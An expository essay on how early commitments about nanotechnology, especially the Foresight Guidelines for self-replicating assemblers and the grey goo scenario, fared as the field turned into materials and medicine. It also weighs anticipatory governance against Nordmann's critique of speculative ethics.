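# Governing technologies that arrive in forms their early regulators did not anticipate

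## Nanotechnology as it was imagined and as it arrived

Nanotechnology is the making and use of things whose working parts measure roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). To most people who fund or sell it today, the word means materials, coatings, medicines and computer chips. When the word became popular in the late 1980s, it meant machines too small to see that would build products molecule by molecule and could also copy themselves.

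Lawmakers, scientists and companies often make commitments about a technology while it is still at an early stage, through laws, treaty clauses, professional codes or public pledges. These commitments rest on a guess about what the technology will become. If the guess is wrong, a commitment may apply to nobody, or to people it was never meant to cover. Nanotechnology is a well-documented case. Its first safety code, the Foresight Guidelines, dealt with self-copying machines that nobody has yet built.

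### The assembler

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler began by contrasting two styles of technology. From the Stone Age to the silicon age, toolmakers had handled atoms in bulk, by chipping, melting, pounding or spraying them. The new style, which he called "nanotechnology" or "molecular technology", would handle atoms and molecules one at a time.

Drexler took living cells as proof that a machine of molecular size can follow a program. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins small molecules in the order the strand specifies. In his account, engineers would learn to design proteins, use protein machines to build tougher machines out of ceramic or diamond, and eventually build what he called an assembler. It would hold a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a workpiece until a bond formed,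 then fetch the next molecule. With such a device, he wrote, people could build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". He later withdrew the broadest reading of that sentence, telling Open Philanthropy that the idea does not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object.

Drexler imagined a device made of about a million atoms. It was a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long, a reader for an instruction tape, and conveyors to bring in materials. He put its speed at a million operations a second because fast enzymes already process almost that many molecules a second, and because an arm fifty million times shorter than a human one should swing about fifty million times faster. He expected the technology to sweep the world within ten to fifty years, or by 2036 at the latest.

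### Why the machines had to copy themselves

At a million atoms a second, one arm would need some 1.6 billion years to place the roughly 5 × 10²² atoms in a gram of carbon. Output at a useful scale therefore requires an enormous number of assemblers, and only other assemblers are cheap and precise enough to build them. Drexler concluded that only programming would distinguish an assembler from a replicator. Operators would let the machines replicate until there were tons of them, then load a new tape and have them build a rocket engine in a vat in less than a day.

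Drexler's arithmetic of breeding rests on two numbers. He estimated that a complete replicator, with several arms, a tape reader and a small computer, would need under 150 million atoms, and rounded up to a billion for safety. At a million atoms a second, a copy takes 10⁹ ÷ 10⁶ = 1,000 seconds, a little over a quarter of an hour. If every copy starts copying at once, the number of machines after *t* seconds is

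N = 2^(t / 1,000).

Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 doublings of 1,000 seconds each, which gives 2³⁶, or about 68.7 billion machines. If only the original machine made copies, there would be 36 new ones. If all the atoms are carbon, one replicator weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms. The population then reaches a ton after about 66 doublings, in about 18 hours, and the mass of the Earth after about 138 doublings, in about 38 hours. These figures agree with the book's "less than a day" and "less than two days".

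The result depends heavily on the assumptions. At one atom a second instead of a million, a single copy would take about 32 years. The calculation also assumes that every copy works and that materials and energy never run out, and Drexler himself said that the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before the replicators outweighed anything much. The danger therefore depends on whether a replicator could live outside the bottle, on materials that are everywhere. Drexler thought that one could. He described artificial "bacteria" that would out-compete real ones and reduce the living world to dust in days, and warned, "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). This scenario became famous as "grey goo". Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who worked on designs for such machines, prefer "global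 ecophagy", the eating of the environment.

### A new meaning for the word

Grey goo reached a wide public through Bill Joy's essay in *Wired* in 2000 and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* in 2002. During the same years, "nanotechnology" acquired a second meaning, which came with a large budget. In January 2000 President Bill Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative to coordinate research across federal agencies. The White House (2000) asked Congress for $497 million, up 84 percent from $270 million the year before, with the largest share, $217 million, for the National Science Foundation. The National Nanotechnology Initiative reports that its funding grew from $464 million a year.

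The definition of nanotechnology determined what that money could pay for. Sandia National Laboratories' press release on the day of the announcement, *Sandia joins national charge into 21st century nanotechnology revolution*, defined it as the manipulation or self-assembly of atoms, molecules or clusters of molecules into structures of 1 to 100 nanometres. This definition did not require a machine, so it included the work of chemists who had spent their careers on fine powders, and the assembler became one distant possibility in a very large field. *The future of nanotechnology*, a 2004 essay in Physics World, called such definitions "impossibly broad" and credited many of the field's supposed successes to years of ordinary research on materials and colloids (fine particles suspended in a liquid).

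Some of the politicians who voted to fund nanotechnology may not have noticed the change. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that when lawmakers in Washington talked of the field's industrial potential, they had Drexler's molecular manufacturing in mind and had little interest in stain-free trousers. This is the magazine's interpretation of their motives, but it fits the field's odd position at the time, when scientists were drawing on excitement about an idea that many of them thought impossible.

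The chemist Richard Smalley was the most prominent of these. He had won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules, and had campaigned for a national research programme. He feared that talk of runaway machines would weaken public support for the programme. His dispute with Drexler appeared in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003 as four letters between the two men, which Baum introduced in *Nanotechnology* (2003).

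Smalley had argued two years earlier that an assembler would need several tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit around the site and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. He said an assembler would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, and the atoms within each molecule would stay in place because they are already bonded to their neighbours.

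Smalley then raised a better objection. If the assembler works like an enzyme, it needs water, and chemistry in water cannot produce silicon, steel, copper or most other materials of modern industry. If it works without water, it relies on a kind of chemistry that nobody had shown to exist. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Conveyors and positioning arms would bring molecules together, as a liquid does in ordinary chemistry, and holding the molecules in place would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley still objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces a reaction other than the intended one, and that the list of reactions that would work reliably this way must be very short.

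So the disagreement was about how long that list was, and in 2003 neither man had an experiment that could settle it. The *Physics World* essay took a middle position. It argued that Drexler's scheme broke no law of physics but underrated the constant jostling by surrounding molecules and the strong surface forces that make tiny parts stick, and it judged the scheme the approach "least likely to deliver results".

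By then Drexler had told Smalley that he called his own goal molecular manufacturing, because "nanotechnology" now covered so many activities. In 2004 he also gave up the self-copying machine. He and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", and Drexler (2004) summarised its message in *You have been 'grey gooed'*: systems that do not replicate themselves offer a simpler and more efficient route to molecular manufacturing. The alternative was a desktop factory with its tools fixed in place. It could make parts for another factory, so output could still keep doubling, but it would depend on people for its materials and instructions and so could not run out of control.

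Drexler had already noted in his 1986 book that a replicator which needs ready-made parts, such as computer chips, stays tied to its suppliers, "helping to keep it on a firm leash". The 2004 paper separated fast growth in output from autonomous replicators, which are machines that carry both the tools and the instructions for copying themselves. The original scenario had joined the two, but only autonomous replicators lead to grey goo. Drexler argued that nobody needed such machines and that no current plan included them, though he did not call them impossible. This left a safety code about replicators with very little to govern, even if molecular manufacturing succeeded.

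### What arrived

The products on sale in 2004 were modest. *Physics World* listed better sun creams, stain-resistant trousers and tennis rackets reinforced with carbon nanotubes, rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms. It also described a drug company's method of wrapping a medicine in a shell of fatty molecules that opens where the body needs the medicine. Chipmakers were already making chips with features smaller than 100 nanometres.

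The last two items grew into the most consequential nanotechnology so far. The COVID-19 vaccines of Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna carry their messenger RNA in lipid nanoparticles, fatty shells about a hundred nanometres across that protect the RNA and get it into cells. Health workers have given billions of doses. Advanced computer chips now hold tens of billions of transistors, with some parts a few nanometres thick. Drexler had expected assemblers to replace the chipmakers' methods, which he classed as bulk technology, but the chipmakers kept refining those methods, using light to print ever finer patterns on silicon.

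These products have their own hazards, which are very different from grey goo. A material that is harmless in a lump may be toxic as a dust or a fibre. The *Physics World* essay pointed to asbestos, which kills in its fibrous form, and advised care with carbon nanotubes for the same reason. It also warned against treating everything small as suspect, since milk is full of nanoscale protein particles. Regulators later had to decide which particles to count, and several wrote legal definitions based on size.

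Molecular manufacturing has meanwhile become a small experimental field. In May 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert et al.) reported building small carbon structures by mechanical positioning alone. The team, at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, includes Freitas and Merkle. Its molecular tools stand upright on a surface, each holding a pair of carbon atoms, and a flat silicon chip hangs above them. The researchers strip hydrogen from a chosen spot on the chip and lower that spot over a tool in steps of 50 picometres (0.05 nanometres). When they pull the chip back, the carbon pair stays on it. A fresh tool then supplies the next pair.

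The largest pattern contains 18 carbon atoms. The team also lengthened pairs already in place into chains of four. Success rates ranged from 84 to 97 percent per step, and the team did all the work at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

The chemistry works in a vacuum, without an enzyme and with the voltage set to zero. In the 2003 argument, Smalley had doubted that simple mechanical motion could achieve this. His point about the length of the list still stands, because the list has only a few entries and a factory would need a great many. The process is also far from reliable enough for a factory. At 97 percent success per step, with no way to repair mistakes, the chance of completing a thousand steps without an error is less than one in ten trillion.

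Building materials molecule by molecule is also much slower than Drexler imagined. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reported in September that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States had built an AI system that arranges single molecules into custom materials. One structure took more than 25 hours, according to Adrien's *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (2026). Drexler's arm would have placed 90 billion atoms in 25 hours. Supporters have not settled on a design either, and Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing architectures report* (2023) compared five competing ones. The molecular factory "remains a long-term goal" forty years after Drexler's book, according to Ventura's *Engines of Creation at 40* (2026).

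### Where a change of form upsets a rule

Artificial intelligence raises the same difficulty today, so this section also uses two terms from AI law. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), that a developer uses to train an AI model. Lawmakers use it as a proxy for risk because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. The models behind chatbots are a familiar example, since the same model may draft a letter, write software and answer a question about medicine.

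Any commitment about a technology has five parts that can fail when the technology takes an unexpected form. The first is the thing it covers. A rule about "self-replicating machines" covers nothing that a sunscreen maker produces. The second is the trigger, the fact or event that makes the duty apply, such as a particle's diameter or a model's training compute, which can stop tracking the danger. The third is the moment it takes effect, often when a product goes on sale, which is too late if the harm can start in the developer's laboratory. The fourth is the people it binds. A code for researchers who expected to build assemblers does not bind a cosmetics company. The fifth is the procedure for revising it, if there is one, which determines whether anyone can repair the other four parts when the technology differs from what was expected.

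## Anticipatory governance and the case against speculation

If commitments fail because the people who make them guess wrongly about a technology's form, one remedy is to depend less on the guess. In the 2000s a group of American social scientists developed such a remedy for nanotechnology, called anticipatory governance. They wanted to make society better at steering a new technology whatever form it took. The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought such work repeated the original mistake, because it still focused people's attention on imagined futures.

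### The control dilemma

Behind the dispute lies a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. City councils in 1900 could have kept motor cars out of their centres with a by-law, but no councillor knew what traffic would do to the streets and the air. Councillors in 1970 knew, and by then suburbs had spread along the roads and many voters drove to work. Collingridge's control dilemma generalises the case:

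1. To control a technology well, people must know its effects and be able to change it, both at the same time.
2. While the technology is young, they can change it but cannot know its effects.
3. Once it is widespread, they know its effects but can change it only slowly and at great cost.
4. So at no time can people control the technology well.

Collingridge's dilemma holds only if nothing useful can be done between the early period, when a technology's effects are unknown, and the late one, when the technology is hard to change. Better forecasting would avoid the dilemma by giving people the knowledge early. Collingridge preferred decisions that are easy to reverse, so that people can still act late. Proponents of anticipatory governance dispute the assumption that control requires knowledge of a technology's actual effects. They argue that people who have already debated several possible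 outcomes, and who work alongside the researchers, can make many small corrections without having predicted how the technology would turn out.

Anticipatory governance can work only for harms that give some early sign. Bosso (2016), in *Settling into the midstream*, recalls that the benefits of DDT and other synthetic pesticides were obvious at once, while scientists took decades to detect and measure the damage. Discussing possible futures offers little protection against such a harm, and Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible looks stronger.

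### What the term means

Anticipatory governance became the guiding idea of the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, which the political scientist David Guston directed. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) defines it as a society-wide capacity to act on many kinds of information to manage new science-based technologies "while such management is still possible".

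Three activities build this capacity. Foresight means working out several plausible futures and opening them to discussion. Engagement is a two-way exchange between researchers and the public, ideally one that helps each side understand the other's values and goals. In integration, social scientists work closely with the natural scientists and engineers who develop the technology, often inside the laboratory.

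Guston takes a further condition from *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008), which is that people must pursue foresight, public engagement and the integration of social and natural science together. He calls this "ensemble-ization" and counts it as a fourth capacity. Members of the public need foresight to give them pictures of the future to deliberate about. The people who write those scenarios need scientists to collaborate with them, and social scientists who enter a laboratory need to know what the public values.

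Anticipation in this sense means preparing for possible futures rather than predicting which one will occur. Guston traces the word to the Latin for "beforehand" and "to take into possession", and connects it with "capacity". A town can hold flood drills without knowing when a flood will come. Similarly, his colleagues drew up several futures without trying to pick the right one.

Anticipatory governance also differs from precaution, the policy of holding a technology back until there is good evidence that it is safe. Guston describes two extremes, "banning" and "doing". His example of banning is calls for a moratorium on nanotechnology research, and his example of doing is the slogan of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair, "Science finds, genius invents, industry applies, man adapts". He is interested in the options in between, such as licences, liability, treaties, technical standards, testing,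 codes of conduct and public protest.

In ordinary technology assessment, experts usually studied a technology that already existed and reported on its consequences. Guston's centre practised what it called real-time technology assessment, assessing technologies during the research and trying to influence that research from within.

Anticipatory governance can at most give the people who write commitments better information and some earlier warning that a commitment needs repair. It is not itself a commitment, since it specifies no covered products or triggers and binds nobody.

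### What the Arizona centre did with public money

In 2003 the US Congress passed a nanotechnology act that called for research on the field's effects on society, attention to social concerns within nanotechnology research itself, and regular public input. The National Science Foundation at first planned to fund one centre to do this work, at about $13 million, but then split the money, giving $6.2 million to Arizona State University and $5 million to the University of California, Santa Barbara, for 2005 to 2010.

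With less than half the budget they had proposed, the Arizona researchers dropped two of their four planned themes. One was equity, which they later took up again. The other was environmental health and safety, the theme closest to the particles companies were already selling. They kept a theme on human identity and enhancement, meaning the use of technology to raise people's physical or mental abilities above the normal range.

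Guston writes that most nanotechnologies on the market showed little sign of the revolutionary potential that justified most investment in the field. For its foresight work, his team therefore wrote short scenes of possible futures based on the scientific literature, and asked nanotechnology researchers to remove technical errors before classes and other groups discussed the scenes.

The team also ran three scenario workshops. One was with a laboratory developing a table-top device to scan small samples of blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appear. Guston reports that this workshop led the researchers to change the focus of their work. Another helped a group that wanted to turn sunlight into liquid fuel, and in the third the Arizona team imagined futures for anticipatory governance itself.

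For the integration work, the centre trained ten doctoral students and coordinated twenty laboratory studies in North America, western Europe and East Asia. The students observed the scientists and tried to influence how they thought about their choices. Guston reports that scientists became more aware of the social side of their decisions, and that some laboratories changed their practice. He does not count those changes or give evidence on whether they made any later product safer or more useful.

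The centre's largest engagement exercise, the National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008, produced better evidence. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), in *National Citizens’ Technology Forum*, describe a month of discussion among 74 people at six sites from New Hampshire to California. Participants read a 61-page briefing on nanotechnology and human enhancement, met in person for a weekend, and then joined nine two-hour online sessions across the sites, some with experts answering questions. At a second weekend, each group wrote recommendations that all its members could accept, and everyone who finished received $500.

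All six groups worried whether regulation would be effective, and all six asked for better public information. Five wanted funders to put treating disease ahead of enhancement. Only three raised environmental effects such as waste and toxicity.

Participants answered questionnaires before and after the forum. The share who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82 to 66 percent, a net change of about a dozen people in a group of this size. Support for a government guarantee of access to enhancements that ordinary Americans could not afford rose from 57 to 63 percent, or about four people.

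Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, examined the effects in more detail. He scored factual knowledge with six questions, giving extra credit for confident correct answers and deducting a point for confident mistakes. He concluded that participants formed better-informed opinions, came to trust others more, and grew more confident in their ability to take part in politics.

Cobb acknowledges that the organisers could not choose panellists at random from the roughly 350 volunteers, and that only 9 percent of those they chose were Republicans. Of the 89 people chosen, four never came and twelve did not complete the second questionnaire, so he could compare answers across the two questionnaires for at most 73. Without random assignment to a comparison group, he cannot separate the forum's effect from that of anything else participants read or discussed that month. He also does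 not think it obvious that such a forum is better than cheaper ways of informing people.

These measurements all concern the participants and do not show whether the forum altered a law, a research budget or a product. No official had any duty to act on the recommendations. Guston concedes the point when he asks who would hold such a forum to influence policy directly. His paper describes how the centre built a capacity but does not test whether that capacity led to better decisions about a technology.

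### Nordmann's objection

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, wrote mainly about human enhancement, the subject that the Arizona centre chose for its forum a year later. He complained of a sleight of hand in the ethics of new technology. In his account it goes as follows:

1. Someone says that if a certain technology ever became possible, it would raise a serious moral question.
2. Listeners agree, because as a conditional the statement is true.
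3. The speaker then drops the "if" and treats the question as one that is on its way.
4. Everyone must therefore start preparing for it now.

The first two steps do not support the third. Someone would have to show that the technology is likely, or at least that a path to it exists, and Nordmann thinks enthusiasts skip this work. They often rely on the fact that no law of nature forbids the technology, but people cannot build many of the things that nature permits. One of his examples is the argument that if molecular manufacturing could arrive within twenty to fifty years, people must prepare now for an age of global abundance and reorganise the economy.

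Nordmann contrasts this with climate change. Politicians and the public first made sure that the warming trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, rather than beginning with the ethics of life under water.

Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is a scarce resource, so attention to incredible futures leaves less for developments already under way. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and the sociologist of technology Arie Rip (2009) complained that ethicists were busy with the privacy problems of mind-reading machines and mostly overlooked deep brain stimulation. Doctors were already using this electrical treatment for Parkinson's disease, and it can also alter a patient's moods and even personality.

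The objection to the slide from "if" to "then" is logical and applies wherever someone makes it. The argument that speculation takes attention away from present issues is a factual claim and needs evidence. Nordmann and Rip count at least ten books, more than a hundred papers and reports, and a dedicated journal on the ethics and social effects of nanotechnology, and they judge that most nanoethics is too futuristic. They do not say what share of these publications dealt with speculative cases, or show that the people who wrote about them would otherwise have written about brain stimulation.

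An experience at Arizona State gives the argument some support. Guston mentions a project team that attended five of a laboratory group's regular meetings to discuss whatever ethical concerns the members had. The members talked most about a problem they already faced, the treatment of their research animals, which were mostly primates.

### The replies, and grey goo as a test

Nordmann and Rip quote a defense of speculation from a 2007 book on nanoethics, whose editors argued that advanced nanotechnology deserves thought even if it is a remote possibility, because its effects would be so disruptive. On this view, a few wasted papers are better than being caught unprepared.

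The philosopher Rebecca Roache went further and called the issue of speculation a red herring. She argued that banning speculative cases would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. In her view, ethicists should ask where their effort would do the most good, whether the problem is current, likely or neither.

Her position fits ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, in which the value of thinking about a danger is roughly

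V = p × L × r,

where *p* is the probability of the danger, *L* is the loss if it happens, and *r* is the share of that loss that thinking now would prevent. A remote danger can then deserve attention if the loss is large enough.

Grey goo shows both the strength and the weakness of this reply. Suppose that runaway replicators would kill eight billion people. At a probability of one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, and grey goo deserves serious work. At one in a trillion, the expected loss is less than a hundredth of one life. Nobody in 2003 had evidence for choosing between those probabilities, as the dispute between Drexler and Smalley showed. Anyone who wants grey goo on the agenda can therefore put it there by picking a higher probability, which is a numerical version of the slide from "if" to "then" that Nordmann criticized.

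The term *r* is more helpful. Some speculation about grey goo was useful because it led to Drexler's 2004 plan to do without autonomous replicators. If the danger was real, that plan removed most of it, and only a few people were needed to produce it. Further essays on catastrophe could add little. The reply to Nordmann is therefore sound for a first look at a remote danger, which takes little effort, but much weaker for the long public discussion that followed.

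Nordmann is right about what the discussion missed. He wrote in 2007 that molecular manufacturing was overshadowing the development of new materials, and new materials are a large part of what arrived. The Foresight Guidelines also passed over them.

The claim that grey goo used up attention that the particles needed is harder to support. Bosso, citing government figures, reports that federal spending on research into nanotechnology's environmental, health and safety effects rose from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010, although that was still only about 5 percent of federal nanotechnology research. Regulators and toxicologists were working on particles while philosophers were still writing about immortality. They might have started sooner without the distraction, but we can't tell that from the budget.

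Nordmann also criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for arguing that, since nobody could be sure human-level AI would not exist by 2050, people should consider the possibility that it would. Nordmann saw this as another attempt to use uncertainty to claim attention. General-purpose AI models now exist and governments are writing laws about them, so it was worth considering the possibility in 2006. Nordmann gave much the same reason for ignoring AI as for ignoring grey goo, but he was right only about grey goo. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* notes that critics of work on AI's worst outcomes now repeat the objection once made to speculation about nanotechnology.

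Nordmann suggests choosing which futures to discuss by looking at the visions used to justify currently funded research. This test excludes grey goo, because the national programme funded materials and chemistry. It would have included AI, which many laboratories were openly pursuing. Its weakness is that a dangerous technology nobody funds today may have a large budget in five years.

Nordmann later criticised anticipatory governance by name in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*. Guston had rejected prediction, but Nordmann thought he still wanted a weaker kind of knowledge about the future, a sense of what is plausible. People can prepare without such knowledge. Firefighters train for an aeroplane hitting a nuclear power station, and pilots for engine failure in a storm, because these things can happen in the world they already know.

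Nordmann argues that people living in a world transformed by a new technology will have values shaped by that technology, so it is paternalistic for people today to judge that world on their behalf. He also thinks that focusing on the future makes people worse at seeing the present, and gives fracking as an example. Fracking was an old idea, but it surprised policymakers who expected the next change in energy supply to come from the latest science.

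In the same paper, he answers Roache, who had counted thought experiments as speculative ethics. He does not object to thought experiments, because the person who proposes one knows that it is made up. He would keep imagined worlds in public debate as proposals that people can like or dislike, without claiming that any of them will come about.

This leaves much less disagreement with Guston. Both reject forecasts and want people to discuss alternatives. The remaining question is whether anyone can say that one future is more plausible than another when the technology would change the society making that judgment. Guston admits that his own team found the concept of plausibility underdeveloped, and they held an international workshop on it in 2009.

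Other writers have looked for middle ground. Armin Grunwald accepts speculation as an exploratory branch of philosophy, provided that writers make clear how little they know, but denies that it can count as applied ethics. Urueña (2022) distinguishes four modes of anticipation, checks Nordmann's criticisms against each, and concludes that Nordmann overlooked how much these practices differ. At Arizona, the workshop on the diagnostic device would pass Nordmann's test because it concerned a machine that a laboratory was already trying to build. Much of the citizens' forum would fail because it asked people about enhancements that were still largely hypothetical.

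### The revolt that did not come

In the late 1990s European shoppers and campaigners turned against genetically modified (GM) food, and supermarkets took it off their shelves. Supporters of nanotechnology expected the same reaction, and that forecast shaped this whole programme more than grey goo did. Bosso reviewed nearly 90 academic papers from 2003 to 2013 on nanotechnology governance and found repeated references to the GM case, especially in the early years. In 2004 Kristin Kulinowski, a nanotechnology researcher, warned colleagues that they would ignore public worries "at their own peril". Fear of a similar backlash also helped persuade Congress to fund public deliberation and education.

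Nerlich (2018), in *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies*, writes that the outcry academics had anticipated did not come, "despite of (or because of)" all the engagement and publicity. Her wording allows for two explanations. Scientists who talked to the public early may have won its trust, or most people may never have taken an interest, so there was no anger to prevent.

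The evidence suggests that the public was not interested in nanotechnology. Cobb cites polls showing that Americans knew little about it when polling began and learned very little more over the following years. Even among the forum's volunteers, 58 percent had heard little or nothing about it beforehand. In March 2010 the reporter Andrew Schneider published a series for AOL News claiming that nanoparticles could cause disease and death and that the government was doing little about it. Bosso notes that the series alarmed nanotechnology's promoters and drew a quick reply from the federal coordinating office, but the public hardly noticed. If good communication had calmed people's fears, there should be at least some sign that they had been afraid.

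The engagement was also too small to have settled national opinion, though it may have done some good. The forum involved 74 people in a country of about 300 million, the centre's monthly science café in Phoenix drew 40 to 50, and a separate network sent demonstration kits to more than 300 museums. The forum's participants ended their month of deliberation less sure that the benefits of enhancement outweighed the risks.

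People can disapprove of a technology they take little interest in. NC State's *Survey Highlights Support For Nanotech in Health Fields But Disapproval Elsewhere* describes a national poll, led by Cobb and colleagues from Arizona State, in which people backed medical uses and disapproved of others. Respondents most trusted university scientists and environmental groups to protect the public. A visible accident might have turned such opinions into a campaign, but products like sun cream and stain-resistant trousers gave people little reason to start one.

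Indifference also hindered regulation. Companies were selling nanomaterials under American statutes written some forty years earlier for ordinary chemicals. Bosso argues that the interested parties could not agree on how to change those statutes, and that basic reform is unlikely until people believe there is a crisis.

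## The Foresight Guidelines: rules for a machine that was never built

The people who took the self-copying machine most seriously also tried to write rules for it. Drexler's book had prompted supporters to found the Foresight Institute, a non-profit in Palo Alto, California, in 1986. The institute and a related foundation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, brought about a dozen people to Monterey over a weekend in February 1999 to draft guidelines for a technology that did not yet exist. The group included Drexler, Merkle, the law professor Glenn Reynolds and the foundation's chairman, Neil Jacobstein, who wrote most of the later versions. In *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*, a talk at Stanford the following January, Jacobstein conceded that the technology "has not quite happened yet".

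The drafters hoped that organisations funding nanotechnology research would endorse the guidelines. They were still debating whether the text was ready for a wide public when Joy's essay appeared in *Wired*. Joy joined a session on the draft in May 2000 and suggested that developers should have to carry insurance. The first public version, numbered 3.7, came out on 14 June. The Foresight Institute's announcement, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), described full development as "still decades away" and presented the intervening years as time for discussion.

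### Version 3.7: conditions for building a replicator

The Foresight Institute arranged version 3.7 of the Guidelines as 21 items under three headings: general principles, development principles and design guidelines. Only one item flatly prohibits a kind of machine: "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." Most of the rest is advice. The drafters discouraged evolution inside a self-replicating system, asked for audit trails of replication, and told developers to guard their designs against unplanned distribution. They wanted only people who had agreed to the Guidelines to receive the means of molecular manufacturing. Anyone could receive the finished products, unless those products threatened global security.

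Under the Foresight Guidelines in 2000, a developer could build a replicator provided it could not replicate in the wild. This rule applied at the design stage, long before any sale, which suits a machine that might escape from a laboratory. Compliance was voluntary. The guidelines proposed insurance discounts for organisations that certified their compliance and, "if possible", a competitive disadvantage for those that refused. They left inspections, laboratory certification and penalties to future versions.

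Zyvex, which aimed to build a limited form of assembler, was the first company to support the Guidelines. It employed both Merkle and Freitas, who had helped write them, so its support is little evidence of how outsiders saw them. Its chief executive, James Von Ehr, wanted funding agencies, including military ones, to require a pledge to follow the Guidelines before paying for advanced work. That would have bound people who had not volunteered, but the drafters never made it a rule.

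### The borrowing from recombinant DNA

The drafters had in mind the precedent of recombinant DNA research. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from different organisms and multiply them inside bacteria. Some feared, for example, that genes from a cancer-causing virus might end up in bacteria living in the human gut. Leading scientists proposed a voluntary pause on certain experiments, and in February 1975 a meeting at Asilomar, in California, worked out how to resume them. *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* (Lewis, 2009) describes two kinds of containment that came out of the meeting. Physical containment meant special laboratories and training. Biological containment meant using bacteria that could live only under laboratory conditions, and gene carriers that could multiply only in certain hosts. The most hazardous experiments needed the strictest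 containment.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines. The Foresight drafters admired the result because privately funded laboratories kept voluntarily submitting experiments for review. They acknowledged that the NIH had relaxed the rules over the years but judged that the rules had worked as intended. They admitted that a molecular machine would differ from a bacterium as a Boeing 747 differs from a sparrow, but thought the case proved that people can prepare in advance. According to Freitas and Merkle, the physicist Freeman Dyson found the Foresight text "a bit too cautious" but was content because the drafters could relax it later in the same way.

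The 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA is a weaker precedent for the Foresight Guidelines than it looks. The technique already existed, the experimenters were known, and they wanted to resume their experiments, so agreeing to rules benefited them immediately. Lewis points out that nobody working towards molecular manufacturing was waiting for guidelines on runaway replicators, and that Asilomar succeeded because its organisers kept to one immediate question that science could answer. He adds that nobody documented a public health hazard from recombinant DNA in the 34 years after the meeting. The precedent therefore supports cautious rules, which can later be relaxed, for a technology already in laboratory use. It offers much less support for choosing safeguards before anyone knows the design.

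### How the safeguards work

The ban on replication in the wild sets a goal, and the other safeguards are ways to reach it. All of them presuppose a machine that makes copies of itself.

The "vitamin" is the simplest safeguard. Designers make the replicator depend on a fuel or ingredient that does not occur in nature and that the machine cannot make, and operators supply it in the factory. A machine that gets out may find plenty of carbon, but it runs out of the vitamin and stops. If each new copy needs one dose and the operators have supplied *V* doses, a population starting from one machine cannot exceed 1 + *V*. At Drexler's rate of one doubling every 1,000 seconds, a million doses would last for about 20 doublings, or five and a half hours. The safeguard works only if the machine feeds, it cannot substitute something common for the missing ingredient, and no copy becomes able to do without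 it.

In a broadcast architecture the machine has arms and tools but no complete set of instructions. A computer outside sends each step as a signal, and every machine in range carries it out. If the operator switches off the transmitter, all the machines stop. Encrypting the signal makes it harder for someone else to take control. Dyson found this emphasis on encryption the most interesting idea in the Guidelines, and wondered whether cells had evolved a similar defense against viruses. Broadcast control assumes a programmable machine that needs orders throughout its work, and an operator who can be trusted with the transmitter.

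The rule against evolution deals with copying errors. Bacteria change because a small error in their DNA often leaves a cell that still works, and sometimes one that works better. The drafters wanted to remove those small steps:

1. The machine stores its blueprint in encrypted form.
2. When it reproduces, it copies the encrypted text without altering it.
3. The new machine decodes the text in order to build.
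4. If a copying error has crept in, the decoded blueprint comes out scrambled, and the faulty machine has no usable plan for making descendants.

With a good cipher, changing one bit of the encrypted blueprint changes about half the bits in the block it decodes to, so an accidental change almost never produces a slightly different blueprint. This safeguard assumes that the machine carries its own blueprint and passes it on to its copies. It matters much less under broadcast control, where the machine has no blueprint to corrupt. It is especially important for machines that depend on a vitamin, because a mutation might otherwise remove that dependence.

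Other items add an expiry date or route control signals through the whole device so that a broken-off piece cannot work alone. Together these measures make an accident much less likely, but they do little against sabotage because a hostile designer can leave them out.

### Version 4: the replicator becomes unnecessary

In 2004 the Foresight Institute rewrote the Guidelines to take account of Drexler and Phoenix's argument that a factory with fixed tools would be simpler and safer than a swarm. Under version 4, developers should use no self-replicating machines in molecular manufacturing and should avoid them elsewhere "except in approved and controlled circumstances". Regulators are to provide approvals "when necessary". The drafters kept the 2000 safeguards as a second line of defence and tightened one of them. They had previously discouraged evolution, and now required that any self-replicating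 machine be incapable of it.

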